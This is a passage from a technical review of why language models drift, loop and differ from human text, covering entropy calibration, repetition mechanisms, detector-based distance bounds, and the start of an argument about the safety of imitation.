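Cao and colleagues also tried temperatures from 0.95 down to 0.8. Each reduction lowered entropy but increased log loss on human text. They treat log loss as a measure of diversity, since a model can have low log loss only if it gives reasonable probability to the whole range of what people write. The temperature at which entropy matched log loss was similar for models of different sizes. This may be why people truncate the distributions of large models about as much as those of small ones.

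Nearly all of the excess entropy must come from prefixes the models wrote themselves, because log loss on human text rose at a temperature of 0.95. If a model were too uncertain after human prefixes, lowering the temperature slightly would improve its predictions of human text. More precisely, as 1/τ increases from 1, the log loss changes at a rate of L − G, where L and G are the averages of L_t and G_t over positions. Since log loss rose, G can't have been much above L. Lowering the temperature corrects the predictions after the models' own prefixes, but it also distorts the predictions after human prefixes, which needed no such correction.

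In Llama 2 and Qwen2.5, instruction training lowered entropy and raised log loss, leaving the largest models with entropy below log loss. Both effects were stronger in larger Qwen2.5 models, but this pattern did not hold in every family. In Llama 3, instruction training appeared to increase the calibration error. Cao and colleagues, who used the same standard code for every family, suspect an unresolved problem with the Llama 3 tokenizer configuration because other users have also had trouble with these models. They hope to repeat the measurement once the problem is fixed.

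Instruction training, truncation and lower temperatures can keep a chatbot's text coherent by narrowing the range of what it writes. A coherent ten-page answer is therefore not evidence that the chatbot's base model is calibrated. The base model could still drift under plain sampling, and the chatbot could predict human text worse than the base model does.

### Calibration without higher log loss

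In principle, a model can be calibrated without this cost. Braverman and colleagues proved that it is enough to apply the temperature to whole texts instead of single tokens:

$$q_\tau(x)\propto q(x)^{1/\tau}$$

Choosing the τ that gives the lowest log loss on human text makes entropy equal to log loss. Because τ = 1 is one of the options, the log loss can't rise.

Suppose a stray token has probability 0.001. After it, the model samples evenly from all 50,000 tokens at each step, while after any other token it samples evenly from about 12. Applying a temperature of 0.9 at each step, as is usual, lowers the stray token's probability only to about 0.0005. Applying the same temperature to whole texts lowers it to about one in 20 million, even if the texts end just ten tokens later. This is because far more texts can follow the stray token, each with a tiny probability. Raising those probabilities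 to the power 1/0.9 shrinks their total far more than it does for texts that follow other tokens.

Unfortunately, the rescaling requires a sum over every possible text. With 50,000 tokens and a length of 1,000, there are about 10⁴⁶⁹⁹ of them.

Cao and colleagues replace the sum with an approximation called future-entropy scaling, which works one token at a time:

$$q_\alpha(x_t\mid x_{<t})\propto q(x_t\mid x_{<t})^{1+\alpha_t}\,e^{-\alpha_t H(x_{>t}\mid x_{\le t})}$$

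This α_t is a setting of the method, unrelated to the α of the toy model. H is the entropy of everything the adjusted model would write after the candidate token. A positive α_t lowers the probability of tokens that lead to very uncertain text. In the stray-token example, it gives the same result as whole-text temperature.

The method works backwards from the end of the text:

1. At the last position, choose α_t to minimise log loss on human text.
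2. Sample many endings from human prefixes and measure their entropy.
3. Train predictors to estimate that entropy from a prefix and a candidate token.
4. Move back one position and use the predictors to choose the next α_t.

The theorem assumes that an efficient learning method can train these predictors to an average error of at most δ on new human prefixes. If every α_t is also within a small tolerance of its best value, the adjusted model's entropy is within about 2δ per token of its log loss, plus a term for the tolerance. Its log loss is no higher than the original model's. The proof starts with human texts and replaces their tokens with the model's, one position at a time from the end. Each replacement changes the expected negative log probability only slightly, and replacing every token changes it from the log loss to the entropy.

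The method is still impractical because it needs a separate predictor for every candidate token at every position. For a text of 1,000 tokens and a vocabulary of 50,000, that is 50 million predictors, each with training data that the model has to generate by repeated sampling. Cao and colleagues present the result as evidence that the increase in log loss is avoidable, and suggest looking only a few tokens ahead in practice. Braverman and colleagues had already tried looking one step ahead with a recurrent network, which lowered the perplexity of the network's own samples by almost 20 points.

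### Work from 2026

*Entropy-Aligned Decoding of LMs for Better Writing and Reasoning* makes a four-token lookahead practical. To draw a token, the method adds random noise to every token's score and picks the token with the highest total, which is a standard way of sampling exactly from a distribution. Lookahead entropy can change a score only within known limits, so most tokens can't come out highest whatever their lookahead entropy is. The method therefore calculates it only for the tokens that could, about four per step by the paper's estimate.

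In the paper's tests, the average entropy of the generated text stayed close to the target log loss, whereas top-p, top-k and min-p missed it even after tuning. The theoretical guarantee is narrower, because it averages over human prefixes and doesn't cover samples that have already drifted. The evidence on quality is modest. A language model judge preferred the method's stories to those from min-p 58 per cent of the time, compared with 54 per cent for top-k. On school mathematics, the method scored 85.37 per cent and greedy decoding 79.27 per cent. All the scores in that test are multiples of 1/82, which suggests it had only 82 questions and the method led by five.

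*Long-Context Generation Is a Sampling Problem (When You Turn Up the Heat)* (Roush, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested much longer outputs from 29 instruction-trained models. One experiment blocked the end token so that ten models had to write 16,000 tokens, and another language model scored each section of the text from 1 to 10. At temperature 1, the scores began near 5 and fell to about 2.5 under every truncation rule.

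Truncation clearly matters at high temperatures. At temperature 2, top-p and top-k produced nonsense from the first section. Top-nσ keeps only tokens whose scores, before conversion to probabilities, are within a set number of standard deviations of the highest, so it keeps the same set at every temperature. Its text was about as good at temperature 2 as at temperature 1, but the quality declined just as much with length.

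Roush and colleagues attribute failures in long texts to small sampling errors that push the model further from familiar text. This explanation fits the collapse at high temperature but not the decline at temperature 1, where top-nσ typically kept only one token per step and so had few chances to pick an unlikely one. The scores don't show whether the later text was repetitive or incoherent. Blocking the end token may also cause some of the decline, since it forces a model to continue after its text is complete. When models could end their own texts, at least 90 per cent of those written under truncation at temperature 1 did not end in a loop and stayed coherent throughout.

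Plain sampling also did well in a long practical task. At temperature 1, Qwen3.5-9B resolved 46 per cent of 50 software issues with plain sampling and the same share with top-p, in attempts of up to 500 steps. At temperature 1.5, it resolved none with either method. This shows that an instruction-trained model can work through long tasks without truncation. It doesn't show that base models have stopped drifting, because Roush and colleagues did not test base models or compare entropy with log loss on human text.

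### What entropy does not show

A model can be calibrated, in the sense that its entropy equals its log loss, and still write nothing like a person. If it gives all 50,000 tokens equal probability, its entropy and log loss are both 10.8 nats at every step, and it writes gibberish. The story model that can read only the last 100 tokens is also calibrated. Whenever it has to choose between "cat" and "dog", its entropy and log loss are both log 2, although almost none of its stories keep the same animal throughout.

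Errors in opposite directions can also cancel out in an average. If half of the samples loop at 0.5 nats per token and half are gibberish at 4.5, the average is 2.5 nats, which could match the log loss. Cao and colleagues use the average for simplicity and suggest that a stricter test could group prompts by the model's entropy.

Rising entropy is better evidence that something is wrong, but it could have several causes. The model may be uncertain because its own prefixes are unfamiliar, as the exposure bias explanation predicts. Its mistakes may make the text resemble the work of a careless author, whose next words are harder to predict. Or it may lack the capacity to keep track of a long text, and so produce prefixes that have no clear continuation. Entropy can rise even when the model has written none of the context. In a test by Roush and colleagues, models had to retrieve values hidden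 in novels, and the entropy of the first token of the answer rose from 0.02 nats with 8,000 tokens of context to 0.37 with a million.

The measured rise in entropy per step counts against two simple explanations. If errors only added up, as with the biased coin tosses or the stray tokens with immediate recovery, entropy per step would stay level. And the decoding rule can't cause a rise under plain sampling. The results also weaken the practical argument that low log loss keeps drift small, because in prose the calibration error fell slowly or not at all as models grew.

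### An experiment that could separate the causes

A decisive experiment would use current base models of several sizes, all trained on the same mixture of data. Each model would write several thousand tokens by plain sampling, and researchers would record the entropy of each sample separately. The published averages do not show whether entropy rises because a few samples derail completely or because the model becomes slightly more uncertain in all of them.

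The researchers would then cut samples just after their entropy had risen and have editors repair the visible mistakes. If those mistakes cause the drift, entropy should fall back to the level of the log loss. If the model can't keep track of a long text, entropy should soon rise again, even though every sentence in the prefix now makes sense.

The test proposed earlier, with natural and inserted mistakes in human documents, could help explain why mistakes raise entropy if it compared entropy with log loss instead of counting errors. If the model correctly infers that the author is careless, entropy and log loss should match after natural mistakes. If faulty prefixes are just unfamiliar to the model, the two should differ after natural mistakes as well as inserted ones.

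The earlier comparison between extra training on human text and extra training on the model's own samples would also work here, with a larger base model supplying the target probabilities. If exposure bias is the main cause, training the model on its own samples should make its entropy rise much less, even if its log loss on human text does not improve. If poor fit is the main cause, entropy should rise less only when log loss on human text also falls.

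## What starts a repetition loop and what keeps it going

A base model usually becomes more certain about the next token as a greedy loop continues, whereas it usually becomes less certain as a plain sample gets longer. Pipis and colleagues plotted the probability of the top token in two looping solutions by OpenThinker3-1.5B. That probability looked ordinary when the final loop began, then rose towards 1 as the loop went on.

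An account of repetition loops has to explain both their onset, when repeating earlier text first becomes the most probable continuation, and their persistence, when the model stays in the loop afterwards. Researchers understand persistence better than onset.

### Why each repetition makes the next more likely

In *Learning to Break the Loop*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022) trained a 750-million-parameter transformer on WikiText-103 and gave it a sentence repeated up to 100 times to measure how repetition persists. They recorded the probability of each token in every copy. For example, they compared the probability of "oranges" after "I love" with its probability after "I love oranges. I love".

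Repeating a sentence just once made more than 90 per cent of tokens more probable than they had been the first time. The probabilities kept rising with almost every further copy until they levelled off. Xu and colleagues call this self-reinforcement. It occurred with sentences from Wikipedia and books, and even with strings of random words. Probabilities rose fastest for sentences that were probable to begin with, which greedy decoding tends to produce.

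People seldom write like this. Immediate repeats make up about 0.02 per cent of the sentences in WikiText-103.

Self-reinforcement traps a greedy decoder much more easily than a sampler. Suppose a sentence has 20 tokens and the model gives each token of the next copy a probability of 0.95. Plain sampling then completes the copy 36 per cent of the time, and completes five copies in a row less than 1 per cent of the time. Greedy decoding copies the sentence forever, and would do so even if each probability were 0.51. Xu and colleagues point out that one different token also breaks the match with the earlier sentence. This may be why He and colleagues saw models recover when they sampled.

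Xu and colleagues then tried to remove the effect with DITTO, a method that mixes artificially repeated sentences into the training data and teaches the model to halve the probability of each token from one copy to the next. After this training, the probabilities fell with each copy. In text generated by greedy decoding, the share of duplicate sentences dropped from 14.5 to 2.9 per cent. Perplexity on human text also improved slightly.

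The model no longer reinforced repeated sentences, but 22 per cent of four-word sequences in its greedy text were still duplicates, compared with 44 per cent before and 1.1 per cent in human text.

### Induction heads

Transformers have a known mechanism for copying. Their layers contain attention heads, which bring information from earlier tokens to the one the network is processing. Working with a head in an earlier layer, an induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and makes the token that followed it more likely to come next. If the text so far is "The soup was cold. The soup", the induction head finds the first "soup" and makes "was" more likely.

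1. At the first "was", the earlier head stores a note that the preceding token was "soup".
2. When the text reaches "soup" again, the induction head searches the earlier positions for a note that matches the current token. It finds the one at "was".
3. The induction head passes on the token at that position, which raises the probability of "was" as the next token.
4. If the decoding rule picks "was", the same search now leads to "cold", and the copying continues.

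The procedure does not depend on what the words mean, so it would also work on random strings like those of Xu and colleagues. It could also explain why the probability rises and then levels off. For example, a ten-token sentence might follow 200 tokens of other text, and a head might give a matching position 20 times the weight of any other. Each copy of the sentence adds one match and nine other positions. The matches would then receive 9 per cent of the head's attention after one copy, 41 per cent after ten and 65 per cent after a hundred, but never more than 69 per cent.

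These weights are invented. Induction heads are a plausible cause of self-reinforcement, but Xu and colleagues measured probabilities without looking inside the network, so their experiment doesn't show that induction heads are responsible.

### Repetition as evidence of more repetition

Self-reinforcement can also be correct. Some documents repeat a line many times, and after ten copies a reader would expect an eleventh.

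Pipis and colleagues reproduced this with random walks on small graphs. A walker goes from a start node to a junction with several exits. At either node it moves on with probability 0.7 and otherwise returns to the start. In a second version of the training data, one walk in 1,000 only moved back and forth between the start and the junction.

An ordinary walk makes a round trip with probability 0.7 × 0.3, or 0.21, while a shuttling walk makes it every time. By Bayes' rule, a perfect predictor would give a probability of 0.30 to returning from the junction on the first visit. That probability would rise to 0.39 after three round trips, 0.84 after five and more than 0.99 after eight.

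The trained transformer behaved roughly this way. Its probability of returning rose towards 1 in most walks when the training data included the shuttling walks, and stayed near 0.3 when it didn't. This resembles the inference about careless authors, except that the evidence is a repeated line instead of a spelling mistake. The inference describes what the model predicts, and an induction head is one way a network could compute that prediction, so the two explanations are compatible.

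### Mistakes before the loop

If a loop starts because the model has reached unfamiliar text, problems should appear before the first repetition. Chiang and Chen (2021), in *Relating Neural Text Degeneration to Exposure Bias*, looked for them in GPT-2. They prompted it with the first 50 tokens of web pages. About 93 per cent of the greedy continuations looped, compared with fewer than 1 per cent under each sampling method.

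Researchers cut 50 greedily decoded texts just before the phrase that the model would go on to repeat, and compared each with the human continuation. Without knowing which was which, they identified the model's text 78 per cent of the time. When the excerpts included the first occurrence of the phrase, they were right 92 per cent of the time. The model's text was often less informative or less coherent.

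Chiang and Chen also examined the network's hidden states, the lists of numbers that each layer computes for each token. They counted how many states from real text lay close to each state from generated text. About ten tokens before the end of the first pass through the phrase, the count dropped below that for the human continuation. When the text was generated by sampling, the count stayed close to that for real text throughout.

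The phrases themselves also encouraged repetition. In another test, Chiang and Chen placed one or more copies of a sentence after the opening of an unrelated article and measured how closely GPT-2's continuation resembled that sentence, from 0 to 1. For phrases taken from GPT-2's own loops, the score was 0.45 after one copy and 0.89 after three. For the opening sentences of human articles, the scores were 0.15 and 0.49.

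Chiang and Chen conclude that exposure bias probably causes part of the looping. Their evidence is weaker than it looks, because even a perfect predictor's greedy text is not typical of human writing, so a reader could often tell the two apart. They also did not compare the looping texts with the 7 per cent of greedy texts that never looped. If those contained as many early mistakes, the mistakes would explain little of the looping.

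### How often reasoning models loop

Pipis and colleagues used a stricter definition of a loop, in which some sequence of 30 tokens must occur at least 20 times in a response. They gave nine open reasoning models the 60 problems from the 2024 and 2025 AIME competitions and collected 20 responses to each problem at each of six temperatures. The table gives the results for greedy decoding. The R1-Distill models learned from responses by DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model, and QwQ-32B is the teacher of both OpenThinker3 models.

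| Model | Greedy responses that loop |
|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 76% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 49% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 37% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 54% |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 43% |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 45% |
| OpenThinker3-1.5B | 30% |
| OpenThinker3-7B | 10% |
| QwQ-32B | 4% |

Under a looser definition that counts ten occurrences of a ten-token sequence as a loop, the figure for QwQ-32B rises to 49 per cent, but nearly all the additional cases the researchers inspected were harmless, such as reusing a long formula.

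A student that had learned its teacher's distribution perfectly would have the same most probable token after every prefix, so greedy decoding would produce the same text from both, including any loops. The gap between 30 and 4 per cent therefore means that some of OpenThinker3-1.5B's probabilities are wrong. The errors may be small, because a shift from 0.51 to 0.49 can change which token greedy decoding picks.

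Problem difficulty also affects how often a model loops. Pipis and colleagues ranked the problems by each model's accuracy at temperature 0.8. OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 51 per cent of its greedy responses to the 20 hardest problems and 13 per cent of those to the 20 easiest. The two Phi-4 models were the exception and looped more on easy problems. They often reached the answer and then got stuck repeating an introduction to it.

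### How a hard step turns into a loop

The first mechanism Pipis and colleagues propose explains why difficulty would cause repetition rather than just mistakes. Suppose the teacher restates an earlier fact 20 per cent of the time and otherwise takes the right next step. The right step is equally likely to be any of ten, and the student can't tell which from the context.

The student minimises its log loss by matching the overall frequencies. Restating has a probability of 0.2 in every context, so the student learns it exactly. The remaining 0.8 has to cover ten steps, so each gets 0.08. In general, if the teacher repeats itself with probability p and the student confuses n steps, the best such student assigns

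$$q(\text{repeat})=p,\qquad q(\text{each step})=\frac{1-p}{n}$$

Under greedy decoding, the teacher takes the right step, which has a probability of 0.8. The student restates the fact, because it gives restating a probability of 0.2 and the right step only 0.08. The next step presents the same choice, so the student restates the fact again. With these numbers, five confusable steps are enough to cause this loop.

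Under plain sampling, the student restates facts no more often than its teacher does. Its learning error affects only which step it chooses, and greedy decoding turns that error into a loop. The error barely raises the log loss if such decisions are rare, as with a wrong choice at the centre of a star graph.

Pipis and colleagues tested the idea with the random walks described above, on a version of the star graph that Bachmann and Nagarajan used. With five exits from the junction, a student that can't tell them apart should give each a probability of 0.14, less than the 0.3 for going back. Under greedy decoding, an 85-million-parameter transformer looped between the start and the junction as predicted. It reached the goal in only 5.5 per cent of walks, compared with the 20 per cent expected from guessing an exit.

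On graphs with shorter arms, the same network learned the right exit and hardly looped. When shrunk to a single layer, it looped again, averaging 53 round trips per walk. Either a difficult task or a small network can therefore cause looping.

This mechanism also requires training data that often goes back to earlier points. This may explain why some models loop heavily after training on reasoning, which often restates and backtracks, while the ordinary instruction-trained versions of Qwen2.5-Math and Phi-4 barely loop.

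### Returning to the same wrong choice

A model can also loop when no step is hard to learn. In a second set of walks, the teacher picks one of five exits at random, follows it to the end and starts again if it has not reached the goal. Each exit should have a probability of 0.2, and the trained transformer's estimates were close, with errors of around 0.05.

But the errors persisted from one visit to the next. The model ranked the same exit first on 80 per cent of consecutive visits to the junction. Under greedy decoding, it therefore kept taking the same exit, and reached the goal in only 44 per cent of walks.

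Some of this preference must come from what the network learned rather than from self-conditioning, in which each choice becomes part of the context for the next. The second-ranked exit was also the same on 60 per cent of consecutive visits, although greedy decoding never chose it and so never added it to the context.

The decoding rule contributes more to the loop here than in the first mechanism. A perfect student would give each of the five exits a probability of exactly 0.2, so they would tie under greedy decoding. If greedy decoding broke every tie the same way, even a perfect student would repeat one exit forever.

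A teacher can prevent the problem by varying its choices. In another version, the teacher lowered the probability of each exit it had already tried by 0.1. After one failed attempt, the tried exit had a probability of 0.1 and each of the others had 0.225. Small errors no longer changed the ranking, and the student reached the goal every time without trying any exit twice.

### What higher temperature repairs

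Raising the temperature stopped most of the loops in both tasks, because the model no longer always picked the most likely token. How well it performed afterwards depended on the size of the learning error.

When the errors were small, as in the second task, the student's walks at temperature 1 were about as short as the teacher's. For the hard task, Pipis and colleagues also trained a model on walks that sometimes explored wrong exits. At temperature 1, this model reached the goal 72 per cent of the time, and its walks averaged 67 tokens, compared with 25 for a perfect learner. A model that gives the right step a probability of 0.08 will need 12.5 attempts on average, even if it notices every mistake. Similarly, higher temperatures removed most of OpenThinker3's loops, but its solutions remained longer than its teacher's.

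To see what the student, OpenThinker3-1.5B, had failed to learn, Pipis and colleagues cut two of its looping solutions at three points and had both the student and its teacher continue. In the first, the student had been restating that each two-letter word is in alphabetical order. All five of the student's new greedy continuations looped, and none of the teacher's did. When the continuations were sampled at temperature 0.7, GPT-5 judged that 34 of the teacher's 50 contained a useful insight, compared with one of the student's 50.

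The teacher also escaped from the second prefix, where the student kept reaching the same contradiction. But from the third prefix, where the student had already looped several times, every greedy continuation by the teacher got stuck too. A long enough history of repetition may trap even a model that would not have started the loop, though three prefixes are too few to show how often this happens.

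### Training data or the trained network

Another explanation, proposed by Fu and colleagues in 2021, traces loops to "high-inflow" words in the text that models learn from. A word's inflow is the sum of its probabilities after every possible preceding word, so generated text keeps returning to words with high inflow. Their theory assumes that each word depends only on the one before it. Under that assumption, the tenth copy of a sentence is exactly as likely as the second, which conflicts with the self-reinforcement that Xu and colleagues measured.

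Li, Lan and colleagues (2023), in *Repetition In Repetition Out*, argue for a simpler cause, repetition in the training data. They measured it as the share of two-word sequences that had already occurred in the same passage. They sorted the passages in each of five text collections by this measure, divided each collection into six equal parts and trained a GPT-2 model on each part. Models trained on more repetitive text produced more repetitive output under greedy decoding. Their output was more than ten times as repetitive as the training text.

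Repetitive passages may also differ in subject and style, so sorting may change those too. Li and colleagues therefore added repetition dropout, which randomly hides repeated phrases from the attention heads during training on the full data. The model then has to predict the text without relying on those phrases. As a control, they hid the same number of random words.

| Training on WikiText-103 | Repeated word pairs in greedy text | Perplexity on human text |
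|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 47.1% | 21.98 |
| Random words hidden | 38.3% | 23.50 |
| Repeated phrases hidden | 9.8% | 28.26 |
| Human text | 3.6% | – |

Hiding repeated phrases reduced loops far more than hiding random words did, so learning from repetition contributes to loops. But it also made the model worse at predicting human text, by 0.25 nats per token. People repeat the names and terms of their subject, so a model that copies these words predicts human text better. When Li and colleagues hid the earlier occurrences of such words from an ordinary GPT-2, the model assigned lower probability to the later occurrences.

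Li and colleagues then retested several earlier remedies and argue that these work because they penalise repetition in the data. One remedy, from Fu and colleagues, merges high-inflow pairs of words into single units. Merging only the pairs that repeat within a sentence worked about as well as merging all of them, while merging the same number of high-inflow pairs chosen at random did not help. DITTO did worse in this comparison than in its developers' own, reducing duplicate four-word sequences only from 33 to 28 per cent, though the two comparisons used different models and text lengths.

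Instruction data had a similar effect. The 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 repeated 48 per cent of word pairs before further training, and 15 per cent after training on Alpaca, a set of instructions and answers with little repetition. Training it instead on instructions made from Wikipedia text, which repeats more, raised the figure to 54 per cent. The two sets differ in more than repetition, so this comparison is less convincing than the dropout experiment.

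The opposing explanation attributes loops to copying circuits such as induction heads. It is hard to separate from the explanation based on repetition in the training data, because a network acquires those circuits from that repetition. Vera Zúñiga (2026), in *What a Cross-Model Fixed-Point Census Can and Cannot Arbitrate About Repetition*, cites work showing that the frequency of repeated word pairs determines whether induction heads form. Repetition dropout does not separate the two explanations either, because it changes what the attention heads can attend to and so interferes with copying as much as it changes the data.

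### The census of 17 models

Vera Zúñiga compared 17 existing models to see whether the training data alone determine how repetitive a model is. The procedure starts a model with two random tokens, adds its most probable next token, and continues with only the latest two tokens as input. The measure is how many of 96 starting pairs end on a token that then repeats forever.

Eight of the 17 models had one dominant endpoint of this kind. Models trained on the same text, the Pile, behaved differently from one another. In the four Pythia models, between 37 and 80 per cent of starts ended on a self-repeating token, compared with at most 5 per cent in three GPT-Neo models. Two of those three also reached a line break most often, as the Pythia models did, but then moved on to other tokens.

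Models trained on the same data can therefore behave differently on this test. The families also differ in their training schedules and other details, and the study does not identify which difference matters.

The endpoints in the census were almost all high-inflow tokens, but they were also very common ones. The endpoint had more inflow than most tokens of similar frequency in only one of 13 models. This agrees with Li and colleagues' earlier finding that inflow mattered little apart from repetition.

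The study has a single author and is observational, so it can't overturn an experiment that changed the training. Its two-token window is a more serious limit. A rule that always picks the same token after the same pair must eventually cycle, because the number of pairs is finite. Every model in the census therefore falls into a cycle, and the census measures what kind. A model that reads its whole prefix never receives the same input twice, so it doesn't have to cycle. In a companion study, widening the window to 16 tokens eliminated the self-repeating endpoints in four of six models. Vera Zúñiga acknowledges that nobody has established how the measure relates to repetition in ordinary generated text.

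### How much is due to the decoding rule

Sampling removes nearly all of GPT-2's loops, which suggests that greedy decoding causes them. Replacing OpenThinker3-1.5B with its teacher removes most of the loops without changing the decoding rule, which suggests that learning error also causes loops. Both can be true, because a loop in the ten-step example requires both a student with learning error and a rule that always takes the top choice, so adding up the two effects would count the same loops twice.

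If the student model OpenThinker3-1.5B had learned its target perfectly, it would loop about 4 per cent of the time under greedy decoding, because its target is roughly QwQ-32B, which loops at that rate. It loops about 30 per cent of the time, and learning error accounts for the other 26 points. This is the best available estimate, but it covers only one student's mathematical reasoning. QwQ-32B's own 4 per cent may also reflect mistakes in what it learned.

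No such estimate exists for human prose, because nobody can run greedy decoding on the distribution of human text. But Li and colleagues found that repetition in the OPT family fell steeply as models grew to 6.7 billion parameters, then much more slowly, and that the 66-billion-parameter model still repeated itself heavily. This may be because greedy decoding loops however good the predictor is, or because the remaining errors are hard to remove.

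The experiment proposed earlier, in which students learn from text sampled from a known source model, could distinguish these possibilities. The source would have to produce varied prose and seldom loop under greedy decoding. Researchers would run greedy decoding on students of several sizes, trained on increasing amounts of the source's text. Any looping beyond the source's own rate would come from learning error. If this extra looping disappeared only when a student's log loss was almost at the minimum, very small errors would be enough to cause loops.

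Researchers could use human text to test whether a model overestimates the chance that a repetition will continue. In a large web corpus that the model has not seen, they could find every place where a sentence occurs two or more times in a row and, for each number of repeats, count how often another copy follows. If the model gives the next copy a higher probability than this frequency, self-reinforcement is an error of learning. If the two match, the model's probabilities for repetitive documents are correct, and greedy decoding keeps the loop going because it never picks the less likely continuation that would end it.

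## How far samples can stand in for human text

Researchers use language models in place of people, for example as simulated customers who test a chatbot or as survey respondents. Each use relies on one of three claims. The weakest is that the model's next-token distribution is close to the true one after a typical human prefix. A stronger claim is that paragraph-length samples are close to human paragraphs, and the strongest is that samples of many pages are close to human documents.

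The stray-token model, which has a one-in-1,000 chance of an error at each step, shows how much these claims differ. The total variation distance between its next-token distribution and the true one is 0.001, but the distance grows to 0.095 for 100-token samples and 0.86 for 2,000-token samples.

Claims about a model's next-token distribution and claims about its samples need different evidence. Log loss on new human text is evidence about the next-token distribution, although nobody knows the lowest loss a model could reach. Claims about samples require comparing samples of the length in question with human texts of the same kind and length, because a comparison of opening paragraphs can't show how the text differs ten pages in.

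### Measuring the distance with a classifier

On an equal mix of human texts and model samples, the best possible judge is right with probability (1 + TV)/2. No real classifier can do better, so if one has accuracy a on texts it did not train on, then

$$\mathrm{TV}(p,q)\ge 2a-1$$

If a classifier is right 90 per cent of the time on an equal mix of samples and human text, the total variation distance between the two distributions is at least 0.8, give or take 0.04 if the test set has 1,000 texts. The distance could still be large if the classifier is right only 50 per cent of the time, because a better classifier might tell them apart.

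Many studies instead report the AUROC, the probability that a detector gives a random model sample a higher score than a random human text. According to *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (2023), the AUROC can't exceed ½ + TV − TV²/2. Solving for the distance gives

$$\mathrm{TV}(p,q)\ge 1-\sqrt{2\,(1-\mathrm{AUROC})}$$

An AUROC of 0.97 therefore implies a distance of at least 0.76.

Judges who are reliably wrong also show that there is a distance between model text and human text. *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (Kang, Wright and colleagues, 2026) discusses a Turing test in which judges took a GPT model for the human in 70 per cent of paired comparisons. Reversing their answers would identify the model 70 per cent of the time, which is equivalent to an AUROC of 0.7, so the distance is at least 0.22.

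Longer texts are easier to classify as human or machine. *How Short Is Too Short?* (2026) fits normal curves to the average log probability per token of each kind of text. At 10 tokens, the human and machine averages are −5.48 and −5.35, and the spread within each group is about ten times the gap between the averages. At 200 tokens, the averages are −3.46 and −3.00, and the spread about equals the gap. A cut-off halfway between the averages classifies texts correctly 52 per cent of the time at 10 tokens and 70 per cent at 200, which would prove distances of at least 0.04 and 0.40.

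Pooling texts from one source makes the source easier to recognise, just as more tosses did for the biased coin. *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (2023) shows that the distance between collections approaches 1 as the collections grow, however small the distance between single texts.

For long texts and large collections, a distance near 1 between samples and human text is hard to avoid and doesn't make the samples useless. It is more informative to compare how often samples and human texts have a property that matters for the intended use, such as self-contradiction in stories.

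The result also depends on which human texts the researchers choose. In *Who Wrote This?*, Schnell (2026) points out that human writing has no single distribution, and cites a 2023 experiment in which seven detectors wrongly flagged an average of 61.3 per cent of 91 essays by non-native English speakers. A classifier may succeed because it recognises a genre or a group of writers. To measure how well a model learned its training distribution, researchers need new human texts from the same mixture of sources.

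*MAUVE* (2021) introduced an earlier measure, which Cao and colleagues used to score their excerpts. The measure turns each text into a list of numbers, groups similar texts into clusters and compares how often each source falls into each cluster. The score is 1 when the shares match. Two sources with matching shares can still differ within the clusters, so a high score puts no upper limit on the total variation distance. The measure also pools all the texts from each source, so shuffling a model's replies among different conversations would leave the score unchanged, even though few replies would still make sense.

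### Short samples from base models

Kang and colleagues had base models write the next turn in Reddit threads and in two collections of chats between people and AI systems. They generated eight continuations for each of 1,024 contexts per collection. The base models scored between 0.95 and 0.97 on MAUVE, well above their instruction-tuned versions. The base models' own turns were also about as predictable to them as the human turns, as expected of calibrated models.

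Other comparisons find differences that MAUVE can miss. *Instruction-Tuned Models Locally Produce More Syntactic Overlap* (2026) reports that base models' replies resemble the preceding text more closely than human replies do. The excess in word similarity was about the same for a Llama model with 1 billion parameters (0.060) as for one with 70 billion (0.061). In *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025), the base version of Llama 3.1 came closest to human style overall. An older base model, davinci-002, also did well, but its texts differed significantly from human ones on three of six stylistic dimensions.

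In *A Training-free Method for LLM Text Attribution*, Radvand, Duenyas and Tewari (2025) report much larger distances. They gave three models with 8 to 32 billion parameters the first 30 tokens of news articles, Wikipedia paragraphs and stories, and sampled 300-token versions at temperature 1. Their detector subtracts the model's entropy at each step from the log loss of the actual token. The difference averages zero on the model's own samples. It was higher on human text, because the models gave the tokens people chose a higher log loss, on average, than their entropy predicted. The AUROC was between 0.97 and 1.00, so the distance was at least 0.76 in every case. With 75 tokens after the prompt, the AUROC was already within two percentage points of its value at 150.

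These figures may not apply to base models. On stories, the average log probability alone separated Llama 3's samples from human text with an AUROC of 0.99, which suggests that the samples were more predictable than the human stories. Cao and colleagues found the opposite for base models on stories from the same forum. Instruction training could explain the difference, since it would make samples more predictable, and Radvand and colleagues don't specify base versions when they describe their experiment, only the models' names and sizes. The two groups may also have formatted the stories differently.

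Evidence about longer samples is scarcer. Kang and colleagues compared sequences of conversational moves, such as requesting or giving information, in dialogues about booking travel and restaurants. For the base version of Qwen3-14B, the Jensen–Shannon divergence from human dialogues was 0.18 for single moves and 0.33 for runs of three. Some of that rise would occur even with a perfect model, because there are more possible runs of three than single moves and the counts for each are noisier. None of these experiments compares base-model samples of several thousand tokens with human documents of that length. The rise in entropy that Cao and colleagues measured over 1,024 tokens is better evidence about the effect of length, and it counts against treating long samples as human text.

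### Assistants are a separate case

Instruction training changes a model's output distribution, so results for assistants are weak evidence about base models. *Frontier models need only one text* (2026) tested whether AI models could name the laboratory whose model had written a news article, opinion piece or story. On 973 texts by models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, the Opus detector named the correct laboratory about 98 per cent of the time at every length tested.

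That accuracy implies a total variation distance of at least 0.93 between any two of the laboratories' outputs. By the triangle inequality, two distributions that far apart can't both be within 0.46 of the same human distribution. So at most one of the three laboratories' models can be within 0.46 of human text, whichever human texts we compare against.

### The safety argument from imitation

Some researchers in AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems act as people intend, hope that a model that imitates human text will be as safe as the humans it imitates. The strongest version of the argument doesn't depend on any theory of what happens inside the model. It treats any harmful outcome as an event, such as "the writer tricks the reader into sending money". If samples follow the distribution of human text exactly, each such event is as likely as it would be if a person from the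 training data were writing. If the total variation distance between the two distributions is v, the probability of any event differs by at most v.

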